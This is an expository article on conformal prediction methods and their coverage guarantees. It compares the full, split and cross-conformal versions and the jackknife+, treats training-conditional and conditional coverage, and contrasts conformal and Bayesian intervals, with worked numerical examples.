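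Here the score of a count is its distance from the average of all 20 counts, which is (314 + y)/20. With 20 examples, the method leaves out y only if y is further from the average than every other count. If y is large, the other count furthest from the average is the smallest one, 10. The distance of y from the average is (19y − 314)/20 and the distance of 10 is (114 + y)/20, so y is further away when it exceeds 23.8. If y is small, it is the furthest from the average when it is below 10. The prediction set therefore runs from 10 to 23.8, or from 10 to 23 in whole numbers. Ronald Fisher's classical formula, which assumes a normal distribution, gives 9.55 to 23.51 and thus the same whole numbers. The twentieth count was actually 16, which is inside both intervals.

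This worked because every distance is a simple expression in y, so the ranking can change only at a few values of y, which we can solve for. The same is true of ridge regression, where every prediction changes linearly with the candidate label. Researchers have also found exact shortcuts for nearest neighbours and for the lasso, a form of regression that gives many measurements a weight of zero.

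Most other methods have to be retrained for each candidate label. Classifying the 2,007 test digits, with ten possible labels each, takes 20,070 training runs. If each run took an hour, that would be more than two years of computing.

### Split conformal prediction brings the rule back

*Split conformal prediction*, which Harris Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman introduced in 2002, avoids nearly all of this work. It has four steps:

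1. Divide the old examples into a *proper training set* and a *calibration set*.
2. Learn a rule from the proper training set.
3. Use the rule to give each calibration example a score, such as the difference between its predicted label and its true one.
4. For each new object and candidate label, calculate the score in the same way, and find the p-value by comparing it with the calibration scores.

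Gammerman and Vovk call this version inductive conformal prediction because learning the rule is an inductive step and applying it is a deductive one. The rule stays the same for every new object and every candidate label, so the method trains only once. If the label is a number, the method doesn't need to try candidates. With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 5 per cent, the prediction set is the rule's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest calibration error.

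The proof of coverage is the same as before, except that the new example is ranked only among the calibration examples. The rule was learned from other data, so it treats the new example and the calibration examples alike. The stated error rate therefore holds with or without a rule, as long as the scoring procedure treats a group of exchangeable examples, including the new one, equally. Full conformal prediction meets this condition by including the new example in every fit, and split conformal prediction meets it by leaving both the new example and the calibration examples out of the fit.

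The drawback is that no example can be used for both learning and calibration. Suppose, in the nine-example problem, that the method learns from 1, 3, 8, 10 and 12 and calibrates on 2, 4, 9 and 11. It scores each example with the same ratio of distances, measured only to the five objects in the proper training set. The calibration scores are 1/6 for 2, 1/4 for 4, 1/6 for 9 and 1/8 for 11. The new object 5 scores 2/3 as an A and 3/2 as a B. Both scores are higher than all four calibration scores, so both labels have a p-value of 1/5, the smallest that four calibration examples allow.

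The full version gives {A} at error rates between 10 and 20 per cent. The split version gives {A, B} at every rate below 20 per cent and an empty set at 20 per cent and above. The underlying scores still favour A, but both labels now have the same p-value.

The result also depends on how the data are divided. If the method learns from 1, 4, 9, 10 and 12 and calibrates on 2, 3, 8 and 11, then 5 scores 1/4 as an A, the same score as 8. The p-value of A rises to 2/5, while that of B stays at 1/5. Two analysts who correctly apply the method to the same nine examples could therefore get different prediction sets.

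In *Cross-conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) describes the trade-off in dividing examples between the proper training set and the calibration set. If the calibration set is too small, confidence varies a great deal depending on how the examples are divided. If the proper training set is too small, the rule is poor and confidence is too low. A common compromise uses two-thirds of the examples for learning and one-third for calibration.

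### Cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Vovk's proposal, *cross-conformal prediction*, uses every example both to learn a rule and to compare with the new example, though not at the same time. It divides the training set into, say, five parts. It learns a rule from four of them, uses that rule to score the new example and the examples in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. To get the p-value of a label, it counts the old examples that were at least as strange as the new one under the same rule, adds one, and divides by n + 1. This takes five training runs instead of one.

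Vovk tested cross-conformal prediction on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, using eight random divisions of the data. Average confidence was about 99.2 per cent for both the split and the cross-conformal versions. Its standard deviation across divisions was 0.109 percentage points for the split version and 0.050 for the cross-conformal version with five parts, so the main benefit was stability. Vovk had no proof of coverage at the time and left it as an open problem.

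The extreme case leaves out one example at a time, which here produces nine rules. For the new object 5, it gives A a p-value of 2/10 and B a p-value of 1/10, the same as full conformal prediction, whereas a single division did not distinguish the two labels. A's p-value is higher because 8 and the new object labelled A tie at a score of 1/4 when the method leaves out 8.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) introduced a closely related method for numerical labels, the *jackknife+*, in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. For each old example, it fits a rule to all the others and records the rule's error on the example left out. It then uses the same rule to predict the new object's label, and draws an interval that extends from the prediction by the recorded error on each side. With 19 old examples and an error rate of 10 per cent, the final prediction set runs from the second-lowest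 lower end of the 19 intervals to the second-highest upper end.

All these methods have a weaker worst-case guarantee. Barber and colleagues proved that the jackknife+ with a target error rate of ε has coverage of at least 1 − 2ε. We can explain the factor of 2 by treating the comparisons as games in a tournament. Each pair of examples, including pairs that contain the new one, is one game. The method leaves both examples out and fits a rule to the rest, and the example with the larger error wins. The new example's true label can fall outside the prediction set only if the new example wins nearly all its games.

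With 20 players, "nearly all" could mean at least 18 of 19 games. If the results followed a single ranking from strangest to most ordinary, only the top two players, or 10 per cent, could win that many. Full conformal prediction has such a ranking because it compares all the examples under the same fit. In the tournament, each game uses a different rule, so the results can be circular. Three players can each win 18 games by beating the other 17 players and then beating one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Since the new example is equally likely to be any of the 20 players, the probability of error can reach 15 per cent, but no higher.

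These numbers agree with the guarantees in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026), which applies conformal methods to a single unit, such as a region that adopted a policy, to estimate what would have happened without the policy. With 20 regions and a target of 90 per cent, full conformal prediction guarantees 90 per cent and the jackknife+ guarantees 85 per cent. The jackknife+ guarantee approaches 80 per cent as the number of examples grows.

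Barber and colleagues constructed examples that come close to this limit, so a better proof could not remove the factor of 2. But these examples are contrived. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which uses the jackknife+ to assess fast approximations of slow computer models, reports that the observed coverage is usually close to the target. Theory also supports coverage close to the target for *stable* methods, whose predictions hardly change when one training example is left out.

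The older *jackknife* centres its interval on the prediction of a rule fitted to all the examples, and it has no guarantee. Barber and colleagues give a case in which its coverage is zero, using an artificial method that always predicts worse with n examples than with n − 1, so that the errors recorded with one example left out are always too small. Another variant, the jackknife-minmax, restores the full guarantee of 1 − ε by stretching the interval to cover the predictions of all the rules, but the intervals are generally too wide. Leaving out larger groups of examples, which Barber and colleagues call CV+, saves time. With ten groups, it takes ten fits and has nearly the same guarantee as the jackknife+.

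### Faster versions of the full method

In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to the full method and looked for ways to avoid the repeated fits. The simplest shortcut is to try only a grid of candidate values and treat any value in between like the nearest grid point. Another is to fit the rule once to the old examples and then adjust it slightly for each candidate label, for instance with a single training step.

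*Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) shows that such shortcuts can fail. The proof of coverage depends on treating all examples equally, but with these shortcuts only the old examples shape the rule in full. In simulations with 100 examples and a target of 90 per cent, coverage was satisfactory with 20 measurements per object but dropped far below the target as the number of measurements approached 100.

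Their remedy is to use the shortcut in the tournament itself. In each comparison, the method removes one old example from the fit, then adds it back together with the new one, using the same approximation. Both examples are then treated equally, so coverage is at least 1 − 2ε however bad the approximation is. In the simulations, coverage stayed close to 90 per cent. On a set of medical data where a grid already worked well, the correction raised coverage from 88.8 to 90.1 per cent and made the intervals only about 2 per cent wider. But it multiplies the computing time by the number of old examples, which cancels much of the time saved by the shortcut.

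Other methods estimate how a single example changes a fitted rule. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) does this for kernel methods, which include support vector machines, and *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (2026) estimates the effect of leaving an example out without refitting. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (2025) derives a formula that needs only one set of error limits for all candidate labels. When the score is the error on an example left out of the fit, this formula reduces to the old jackknife. The jackknife works well in practice partly because, for stable methods, it is close to a method with a proper guarantee.

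Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of estimate to neural networks in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*. They trained the network once on all the old examples, then treated it as approximately linear near its final weights, so that each error became a simple expression in the candidate label, as it does in ridge regression. The table compares their intervals with those of split conformal prediction, which used half the training examples for calibration. The target is 90 per cent coverage.

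| Data set | Examples | Width, split | Width, approximate full | Coverage, split | Coverage, approximate full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 2.55 | 1.59 | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| Boston | 506 | 10.64 | 9.18 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Protein | 45,730 | 13.04 | 10.24 | 89.8% | 87.5% |
| Facebook | 81,311 | 16.39 | 18.40 | 90.0% | 90.5% |

On the smallest data set, the approximate method's intervals were more than a third narrower. Its coverage of 87.4 per cent was within the range that Tailor and colleagues accept as chance variation for a set of that size. The same shortfall on the protein data was too large to be chance, so the intervals there were narrower partly because they fell short of the target coverage. On the Facebook data, the approximate method was worse. The gains are therefore most convincing where examples are scarce, as one would expect if the split version's main drawback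 is the data it sets aside.

A network that uses *in-context learning* reads the examples as part of its input and predicts the new label without changing its weights. Trying another candidate label then means running the network again on a slightly different input rather than retraining it. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) and *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) both use this to make full conformal prediction computationally practical. The scores still must not depend on the order of the examples, which restricts networks that read them as a sequence.

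### Choosing a version

For large neural networks, people nearly always use the split version. Training such a network even twice may take too much computation, let alone once for every new object and candidate label. The approximations don't yet solve this. The central calculation in Tailor and colleagues' method takes eight times as long when the number of weights doubles, unless it is simplified further. The split version only has to run the trained network once on the calibration examples. Where labelled examples are plentiful, setting aside a few thousand does little harm.

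Setting data aside for calibration can do considerable harm when there is less of it. Tailor and colleagues also trained a network to draw boxes around the faces of cats and dogs, using roughly 2,900 photographs. When they set aside a quarter of these for calibration, the share of badly placed boxes rose from 20.1 to 27.5 per cent. Prediction sets have to be larger to make up for a weaker network.

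Full conformal prediction is therefore most attractive when examples are few and the method is quick to fit or has an exact shortcut. It uses every example for both learning and calibration, keeps the exact guarantee, and gives the same answer to everyone who uses the same data and score. When fitting is too slow for that but not prohibitively slow, the jackknife+ and cross-conformal prediction still use all the data, but their guarantee is weaker, which seldom matters in practice. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* uses full conformal prediction only for methods that are quick enough to refit for every candidate value, and for the others it also offers the jackknife+.

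Sometimes only the split version is possible. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic network may never see the data it was trained on, so it can't refit the network. It can still use the network to score a few hundred of its own patients with known diagnoses, then use those scores to put an error rate on the next prediction.

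## Why do inductive guarantees have two numbers and transductive ones only one?

An inductive guarantee needs two numbers because it concerns the particular rule a predictor has learned, and an unlucky training set can lead to a bad rule. The first number, ε, limits the rule's error rate, and the second, δ, limits the probability of such a training set. A transductive guarantee has only ε, the probability that a prediction is wrong, because it averages over training sets and new objects together. Gammerman and Vovk describe this contrast and think it is more fundamental than whether a predictor stores a rule.

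Let D be the training set, and let err(D) be the probability that a prediction based on D is wrong about a new example drawn at random. The two kinds of guarantee are then:

- two numbers: P(err(D) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ
- one number: the average of err(D) over all training sets is at most ε

In the two-number guarantee, P is a probability over training sets only, because err(D) already averages over new examples.

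A hospital has one set of records and uses it for thousands of patients. To test a one-number guarantee directly, it would have to collect fresh records for every patient, make a single prediction from them, and count the errors across many patients. Gammerman and Vovk admit that this scheme is artificial, and that it would be an exaggeration to say the result controls the number of errors.

An average error rate of 10 per cent could mean that every training set gives an error rate of 10 per cent. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2022) points out that it could also mean that nine training sets in ten give no errors and the tenth gives only errors. A hospital with the tenth training set would be wrong about every patient, even though the guarantee of a 10 per cent average held.

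### Ninety-nine calibration examples

For split conformal prediction, we can calculate exactly how much the error rate varies between calibration sets. Suppose a hospital calibrates an already trained diagnostic network on 99 patients, with a stated error rate of 10 per cent. For each new patient, it keeps the diagnoses whose nonconformity scores are no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Its actual coverage is the share of all future patients whose true diagnosis scores at or below that cut-off. As *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes, this share depends on the calibration set but is fixed once calibration is complete.

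To find how the coverage varies, we can replace each calibration score with its percentile, the share of the population that scores lower. If the scores are continuous, the percentiles of randomly drawn patients are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, regardless of the network or the disease. The hospital's coverage is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 such percentiles, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution with density at c proportional to c⁸⁹(1 − c)⁹. With n calibration examples and a cut-off at the kth smallest score, the distribution is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), as *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) proves by the same argument.

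The mean of Beta(90, 10) is 90 per cent and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. The one-number guarantee controls only the mean. To see how often calibration goes badly, one has to look at the lower tail, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out. Coverage is below 85 per cent when at least 90 of the 99 random numbers are below 0.85. On average about 84 of them are, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of 90 or more:

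P(coverage < 0.85) = Σ C(99, j) · 0.85ʲ · 0.15⁹⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.06, summing over j from 90 to 99

About one hospital in 17 would therefore have coverage below 85 per cent, and 46 per cent of hospitals would have less than the stated 90 per cent. A hospital could not tell from its calibration scores alone whether its coverage was too low.

With 999 calibration patients, the standard deviation falls to just under 1 point, and the chance of coverage below 85 per cent falls to less than one in 100,000. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) similarly compares 1,000 calibration examples with 100, and concludes that with 100 the average no longer usefully indicates the coverage a user will get.

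### From one number to two

The calculation for 99 patients is already an (ε, δ) statement: with probability 94 per cent over calibration sets, the error rate is at most 15 per cent. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the general result. If a split conformal method has n calibration examples and a stated error rate ε, then with probability at least 1 − δ its actual error rate is at most

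ε + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This formula is convenient but crude. For n = 99, ε = 10 per cent and δ = 6 per cent, it gives a limit of about 22 per cent, whereas the exact binomial calculation, which Vovk also provides, gives 15 per cent.

A hospital that wants to be confident of 90 per cent coverage can run the method at a stricter error rate, though the prediction sets will be larger. Setting ε to 5 per cent moves the cut-off from the 90th to the 95th smallest calibration score and reduces the chance that coverage falls below 90 per cent from 46 to 2.5 per cent.

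Statisticians gave both kinds of guarantee long before conformal prediction. In 1941 Samuel Wilks asked how many items one must measure to set *tolerance limits*, limits that contain a given share of a population with a given probability. Suppose a factory measures 93 bolts and takes the smallest and largest lengths as its limits. With probability 95 per cent, at least 95 per cent of all its bolts will lie between them. On average over samples, the share between them is 92/94, or about 98 per cent. Split conformal prediction does the same with calibration scores instead of bolt lengths, using only an upper limit, and Vovk shows how to derive his results from the classical ones. In *Cross-conformal predictors*, he uses the older terms, calling a region with a one-number guarantee an "expectation tolerance region" and a region with a two-number guarantee a tolerance region for a proportion.

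The same method can therefore have a guarantee of either kind. A guarantee needs one number if it averages over training sets and two if it doesn't, and this choice is separate from whether to extract a rule. For example, the average error rate of an inductive method can be stated with a single number. But split conformal prediction includes an inductive step, and the second number depends on that step.

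### Full conformal prediction without a second number

Bian and Barber proved that no two-number guarantee of this kind holds for full conformal prediction without further assumptions. Their proof uses a perverse prediction method. In a simplified version, suppose each patient's record number ends in a digit from 0 to 9, with all ten equally common. To predict a patient's blood pressure, the method adds up the final digits of all the *other* patients' record numbers in the enlarged training set. If the total ends in 0, it predicts an absurdly high value, and otherwise an ordinary one. The order of the patients doesn't affect its predictions, so the method can be used to define a valid nonconformity score.

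For the new patient, "all the others" are the patients in the original training set. If their digits add up to a number ending in 0, the method makes an absurd prediction for every new patient. For an old patient, the total leaves out that patient's digit and includes the new patient's, so it ends in 0 for only about one old patient in ten. The new patient therefore ranks among the strangest tenth. At a stated error rate slightly above 10 per cent, and with a large training set, full conformal prediction leaves out the true blood pressure of practically every new patient. This happens with one training set in ten. Coverage is close to 100 per cent with the others, so average coverage is as guaranteed.

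Bian and Barber use a finer division than ten digits, which they picture as a clock whose hand moves forward with each patient. They show that coverage is at most 1/n² for at least a fraction ε − 6√(ln n / n) of training sets of size n. With ε at 10 per cent, this fraction is negative until n reaches about 38,000, so the bound is uninformative for smaller training sets. With a million examples, at least 7.7 per cent of training sets lead to almost certain error. The same result holds for the jackknife+. CV+, which leaves out larger groups, has a two-number guarantee, but at roughly twice the stated error rate.

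In full conformal prediction, every score depends on all the examples, so a chance property of the training set, such as the sum of its digits, can shift the new example's score relative to all the others. Split conformal prediction avoids this because it fixes its scoring rule before calibration. Given that rule, the calibration scores are independent draws, so with enough of them their 90th percentile should be close to the population's.

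The example with record numbers is artificial, but Bian and Barber found a milder failure with an ordinary method. They fitted ridge regression with almost no penalty to 500 simulated examples, aiming for 90 per cent coverage. They varied the number of measurements per object and repeated the experiment 200 times for each number. With 125, 250 or 1,000 measurements, the error rate of full conformal prediction stayed near 10 per cent from one training set to the next. With 500 measurements, equal to the number of examples, it varied widely and was far above 10 per cent in many repetitions. Ridge regression with so little penalty is extremely sensitive to individual examples when the numbers of measurements and examples are nearly equal. The error rate of split conformal prediction stayed near 10 per cent throughout, even with 250 measurements, where its own rule, fitted to 250 examples, was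 just as unstable.

### Stable methods

Bian and Barber suspected that stability was the missing condition, and *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (Liang and Barber, 2023) showed that they were right. A method is stable in this sense if adding m examples to its n training examples hardly changes its predictions. The proof uses m hypothetical further examples as a test batch. If the batch is large, its share of errors is close to err(D). A rule fitted to D and the batch together treats all n + m examples equally, and stability ensures that a rule fitted to D alone predicts much like it. The digit method fails this condition completely, because one more patient can change its prediction from ordinary to absurd.

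Their guarantee applies to prediction sets that the user has widened slightly, and it is looser than the one for split conformal prediction. For a perfectly stable method with 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most 4.6 percentage points above ε with 97 per cent probability. For a split method that uses half of these examples for calibration, the limit is 1.9 points. These are proven bounds, and the full version may well do better than its bound.

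*Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* shows that the sets need no widening in large samples if the scores are stable, do not grow without limit and have a continuous distribution. It also shows that, for slightly widened sets, the result holds at all error rates at once, so a user can choose ε after looking at the training data.

It is hard to know whether a method is stable. Some methods, such as ridge regression with a substantial penalty, are stable by construction, but most modern ones are too complicated to analyse. Testing them doesn't solve the problem, because any assumption-free test for stability will hardly ever certify a method as stable, even when it is, according to a 2023 result by Kim and Barber that Liang and Barber cite. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore develops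 two-number guarantees for the split version. The lack of a second number for the full version matters most to someone with only a few dozen examples.

### Errors that come one at a time

A one-number guarantee becomes much stronger if the predictor learns the true label after each prediction and adds the example to its training set. Gammerman and Vovk call this the *on-line* setting. To state the result exactly, they need a small change in the p-value. Instead of counting every example that ties with the new one, the *smoothed* p-value counts only a random fraction η of the ties, with η drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each prediction:

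p = (number of stranger examples + η × number of ties, counting the new example) / (n + 1)

In the nine-example problem, where 5 with the label A tied with 8 as the strangest example, the p-value changes from 2/10 to 2η/10, which can be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent depending on the random number η. This randomness is unattractive in a medical setting, but it makes the probability of error exactly ε, whereas the ordinary method only keeps it at or below ε.

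If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, a smoothed conformal predictor in the on-line setting errs at each step with probability ε, *independently* of its errors at other steps. By the law of large numbers, its error rate converges to ε. An ordinary conformal predictor never makes more errors than the smoothed one, so its long-run error rate is at most ε.

The independence is surprising because successive predictions use almost the same training set, but record floods are independent in the same way. If yearly floods are independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the tenth is the highest so far is one in ten, whether or not the ninth was a record. A record in the ninth year depends only on the order of the first nine floods, and that order doesn't affect the chance that the tenth exceeds them all. A p-value is a rank of the same kind, so earlier p-values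 don't help predict the next one.

Gammerman and Vovk tested this on a set of 9,298 handwritten digits, using nearest neighbours and an error rate of 2.5 per cent. They report about 250 errors in some 10,000 predictions, and about 300 prediction sets with more than one digit. If errors were independent at that rate, 9,298 predictions would produce about 232 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, so the result agrees with the theorem. They had first put the digits in random order, which makes the examples exchangeable. The experiment therefore checks the method but does not show that it would work as well on digits as they arrive at a post office.

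Even the perverse digit method passes this test. With any one training set it is either wrong or right about nearly everybody, but each new patient changes the digit total, so its errors are scattered like those of any other method. The theorem gives the chance of error for someone who knows only the earlier errors, while someone who also knew the whole population could see when the current training set was bad.

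Gammerman and Vovk acknowledge that a predictor is not much use if it is told every true label. If a person at a mail sorting centre reads every zip code to give the program feedback, the centre doesn't need the program. They therefore consider feedback that arrives late or only for some objects. The share of errors still converges to ε if the steps at which feedback arrives, n₁, n₂ and so on, satisfy nₖ/nₖ₋₁ → 1. A label for every tenth letter is enough, but feedback only after letters 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not, because by the time each new label arrives, the program has made about half of its predictions from the same training set.

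### Errors that share one calibration set

People usually calibrate once and then make a batch of predictions with no feedback. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, worked out how the errors in such a batch depend on one another. If the scores are independent draws, the errors are independent given the calibration set. But if you don't know how good the calibration set is, each error is evidence that it is bad.

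The p-values follow a *Pólya urn*. The urn starts with n + 1 balls, each of a different colour. After each draw, the ball is returned along with another of the same colour, so a colour that has been drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. Each colour corresponds to a gap between neighbouring calibration scores, including the open-ended gaps below the lowest score and above the highest. If one new score falls in a gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score is more likely to fall there too.

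With 99 calibration examples and ε at 10 per cent, ten of the 100 colours mean an error. The first prediction is wrong with probability 10/100. If it is wrong, the probability that the second is wrong rises to 11/101, or 10.9 per cent. These small changes accumulate. If 20 of the first 100 predictions are wrong, the probability that the next is wrong is 30/200, or 15 per cent. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the expected number of errors is 100 whether or not the errors are independent, but the standard deviation is 31, compared with 9.5 under independence. If the errors were independent, three-quarters of batches would have within about 11 errors of the expected number. In a hospital that uses one shared calibration set, 140 errors would not be surprising.

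Gazin and colleagues also give a two-number guarantee for a batch. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 predictions, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the share of errors exceeds ε by no more than about 7 percentage points. This holds for all values of ε at once, so a user may look at the prediction intervals before choosing ε. The guarantee needs only exchangeable scores, so the scores can use the unlabelled new objects, as they do in the widest-gap method. If the scores are independent, one can also bound the error rate for the calibration set in hand.

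### One particular object

A patient may want an error rate for people with exactly the same symptoms, age and history. That means fixing the object as well, and averaging only over its possible labels and over training sets. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Vovk remarks that if a method has a 10 per cent error rate for men and none for women, both can be unhappy with a stated rate of 5 per cent.

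No useful method can guarantee coverage for each particular object without assumptions about the distribution. Vovk proved this in 2012, building on a lemma from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a patient with abdominal pain has a temperature that, measured to enough decimal places, no earlier patient has had. Imagine a second population identical to the real one except in a very narrow band around this temperature, where everyone has renal colic. If the band is narrow enough, the hospital's records almost never include anyone from it, so the records from the two populations look the same and the method must give practically the same answers in both. To guarantee 95 per cent coverage for this patient in the second population, the method must include renal colic in its prediction set at least 95 per cent of the time. It must therefore include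 renal colic just as often in the real population, even if the patient's symptoms clearly indicate something else.

The same argument applies to every other diagnosis. With nine possible diagnoses, the average prediction set must contain at least 0.95 × 9, or about 8.6, of them. If the label is a number, the prediction interval must be infinitely long at least 95 per cent of the time.

The argument fails if the same object appears repeatedly. If a hospital's records contain only sex and age in years, it can group the records of all its 43-year-old women and calibrate on those alone. But the detail that makes good predictions possible also makes each patient's record unique, which leaves no such group to calibrate on.

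### Promises that can be kept

A weaker goal is 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients, however the group is defined. An overall error rate of 0.5 per cent trivially achieves this, because even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the patients, the error rate among them would be 5 per cent. Barber and colleagues proved that, when objects are continuous, no method can do essentially better, so this goal is essentially as demanding as 99.5 per cent coverage overall.

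A hospital can do much better by naming the groups in advance and calibrating each one separately. A woman under 40 is then compared only with other women under 40, and the usual proof applies within each group. However, each group has fewer examples. Dividing 95 calibration patients equally between five groups leaves 19 in each, the smallest number that can exclude any label at an error rate of 5 per cent. The standard deviation of coverage within a group is then almost 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 for all the patients together.

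Vovk also groups examples by their label, so a hospital can promise that the prediction set will leave out appendicitis for at most 5 per cent of the patients who have it. The hospital can choose a stricter rate for dangerous diseases than for harmless ones. Someone who receives a prediction set without appendicitis might easily misread this promise as meaning that their chance of having the disease is at most 5 per cent. That chance also depends on how common the disease is.

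If the groups overlap, as groups of similar patients do, Barber and colleagues give each patient the widest interval required by any sufficiently large group that includes that patient. When the VC dimension of the family of groups is small compared with the number of calibration examples, the intervals are close to the best that this approach allows. When it is more than about twice the number of examples, a method that relies on exchangeability alone must again give intervals as wide as the trivial solution's. For groups of patients within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements, so a hospital with 1,000 records and 2,001 measurements per patient would do no better than the trivial solution.

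A weaker guarantee holds for most objects but doesn't identify them. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that if overall coverage is at least 1 − ε, then all but a share s of objects have coverage of at least 1 − ε/s. With ε at 5 per cent and s at 20 per cent, at least 80 per cent of patients have coverage of 75 per cent or more. Otherwise, more than a fifth of patients would have error rates above 25 per cent, and the overall error rate would exceed 5 per cent. The bound falls to zero when s is as small as ε, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result.

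Colombo also gives a bound that improves as coverage becomes more even across objects. On four data sets, the estimated variance of coverage was between 0.007 and 0.015. If the variance is 0.007, ignoring the error in that estimate, the 75 per cent figure rises to about 78 per cent. But each local estimate used only a few neighbouring examples, so much of the measured variance could be noise. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers other measures of unevenness, because two methods with the same overall coverage can differ greatly in how evenly they cover objects.

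A stronger guarantee about one object requires the assumption that similar objects have similar labels. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) bounds coverage at a chosen object under assumptions of this kind. These assumptions rule out the sudden change in a narrow band that the impossibility proof relies on.

### What a doctor may tell one patient

Suppose a clinic calibrates its method on 99 patients at an error rate of 5 per cent, and the method predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 to 15 points. The doctor can tell him that ranges produced this way are right for about 95 per cent of patients, provided that the clinic's new patients are comparable with those in its records. She can add that the figure for her own clinic could be somewhat lower, but there is only about a 2.5 per cent chance that it is below 90 per cent.

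She can't justifiably tell him that *his* blood pressure has a 95 per cent chance of falling by 10 to 15 points, because he might be 23 and the method might be wrong about nearly everyone under 25. If the clinic has calibrated the method separately for under-25s, she can give him the figure for that group, though it will be less certain because it is based on fewer patients. If he asks about people exactly like himself, she has to say that the records contain none, and that any figure would depend on how far she is willing to assume that he will respond as similar patients do.

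## What must be assumed in place of a rule?

The doctor's figure of 95 per cent holds only if her new patients are comparable with those in her records. A predictor that doesn't use a rule still needs this assumption, in the form of exchangeability. Learning theorists usually also assume a hypothesis class, and Bayesian statisticians add a *prior distribution*, which is the probability assigned to each possible rule before seeing any data.

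In the nine-example problem, these starting points give different kinds of answer about the new object 5. The class of cut-off rules leaves both labels open, since a cut-off between 4 and 5 makes 5 a B and one between 5 and 8 makes it an A. If we add a prior under which every cut-off between 0 and 13 is equally probable, the examples eliminate all but those between 4 and 8. Three-quarters of these lie above 5, so 5 is an A with probability 75 per cent. Full conformal prediction uses neither a class nor a prior. At an error rate of 15 per cent it gives {A}, but that rate applies to the procedure, not to this particular 5. The Bayesian probability does apply to this 5, and the patient wanted that kind of answer from his doctor. But it depends on the prior, and one that favoured cut-offs just above 4 would have made B the more probable label.

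A badly chosen hypothesis class does less damage than a badly chosen prior. Under the usual guarantee, the learner will do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. This remains true when the best rule is poor, though the guarantee is then of little use. Gammerman and Vovk concede that independent draws from one distribution are a strong assumption, but they call it much weaker than a statistical model with a few unknown parameters and a prior for them.

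### A badly wrong prior

Gammerman and Vovk recount an experiment from 2001 that shows the effect of a wrong prior. It used artificial data, because with real data nobody can be sure that a prior is right. Each object was a list of five numbers between −10 and 10, and its label was a weighted sum of the five plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenters drew the five weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then generated 100 training objects and 100 test objects. They did this ten times, with new weights each time.

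They compared two predictors. The Bayesian one calculated the probability distribution of each new label and gave the shortest interval with the required probability. The conformal one used the errors of ridge regression as its nonconformity scores. Both had a parameter *a*, which set the assumed variance of the weights to 1/*a*. The true variance was 1, so the correct value of *a* was also 1. With *a* = 1, both predictors had the required coverage, and their intervals were almost the same width.

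The experimenters then set *a* to 10,000, which assumes weights a hundred times smaller than the real ones. Only about 15 per cent of the labels fell inside the Bayesian 90 per cent intervals, which were hardly any wider than before. The conformal intervals grew wide and kept their coverage.

A rough calculation explains both results. With 100 examples, the wrong prior shrinks the estimated weights to about a quarter of their true size, so the predictions typically miss by about 10. The Bayesian intervals extend less than 2 on either side, because under this prior nearly all the remaining error should come from the noise. They would have to be about ten times as wide to contain 90 per cent of the labels. The conformal intervals are that wide because the predictor makes equally large errors on the training examples.

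The prior in this experiment was wrong by a factor of 100, and a statistician who compared the fitted values with the training labels would have noticed. More data would also have helped, since by the same calculation 10,000 training examples would raise the Bayesian coverage to about 88 per cent. But nothing in the intervals themselves showed that the prior was wrong. Gammerman and Vovk conclude that a wrong model can make conformal predictions useless but harmless, whereas it can make Bayesian predictions misleading. Their conclusion that conformal predictions are harmless depends on exchangeability, which the experimenters had built into the data.

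### Exchangeability and independent draws

Conformal prediction assumes only exchangeability, while most machine learning assumes independent draws. Vovk explains that the two assumptions are essentially equivalent for infinite sequences. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had picked a probability distribution at random and then drawn every example independently from it.

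For finite sequences, the assumptions can differ a great deal. The numbers from 1 to 10 in random order are exchangeable, but ten independent draws from a single distribution would produce each number exactly once with probability at most 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04 per cent.

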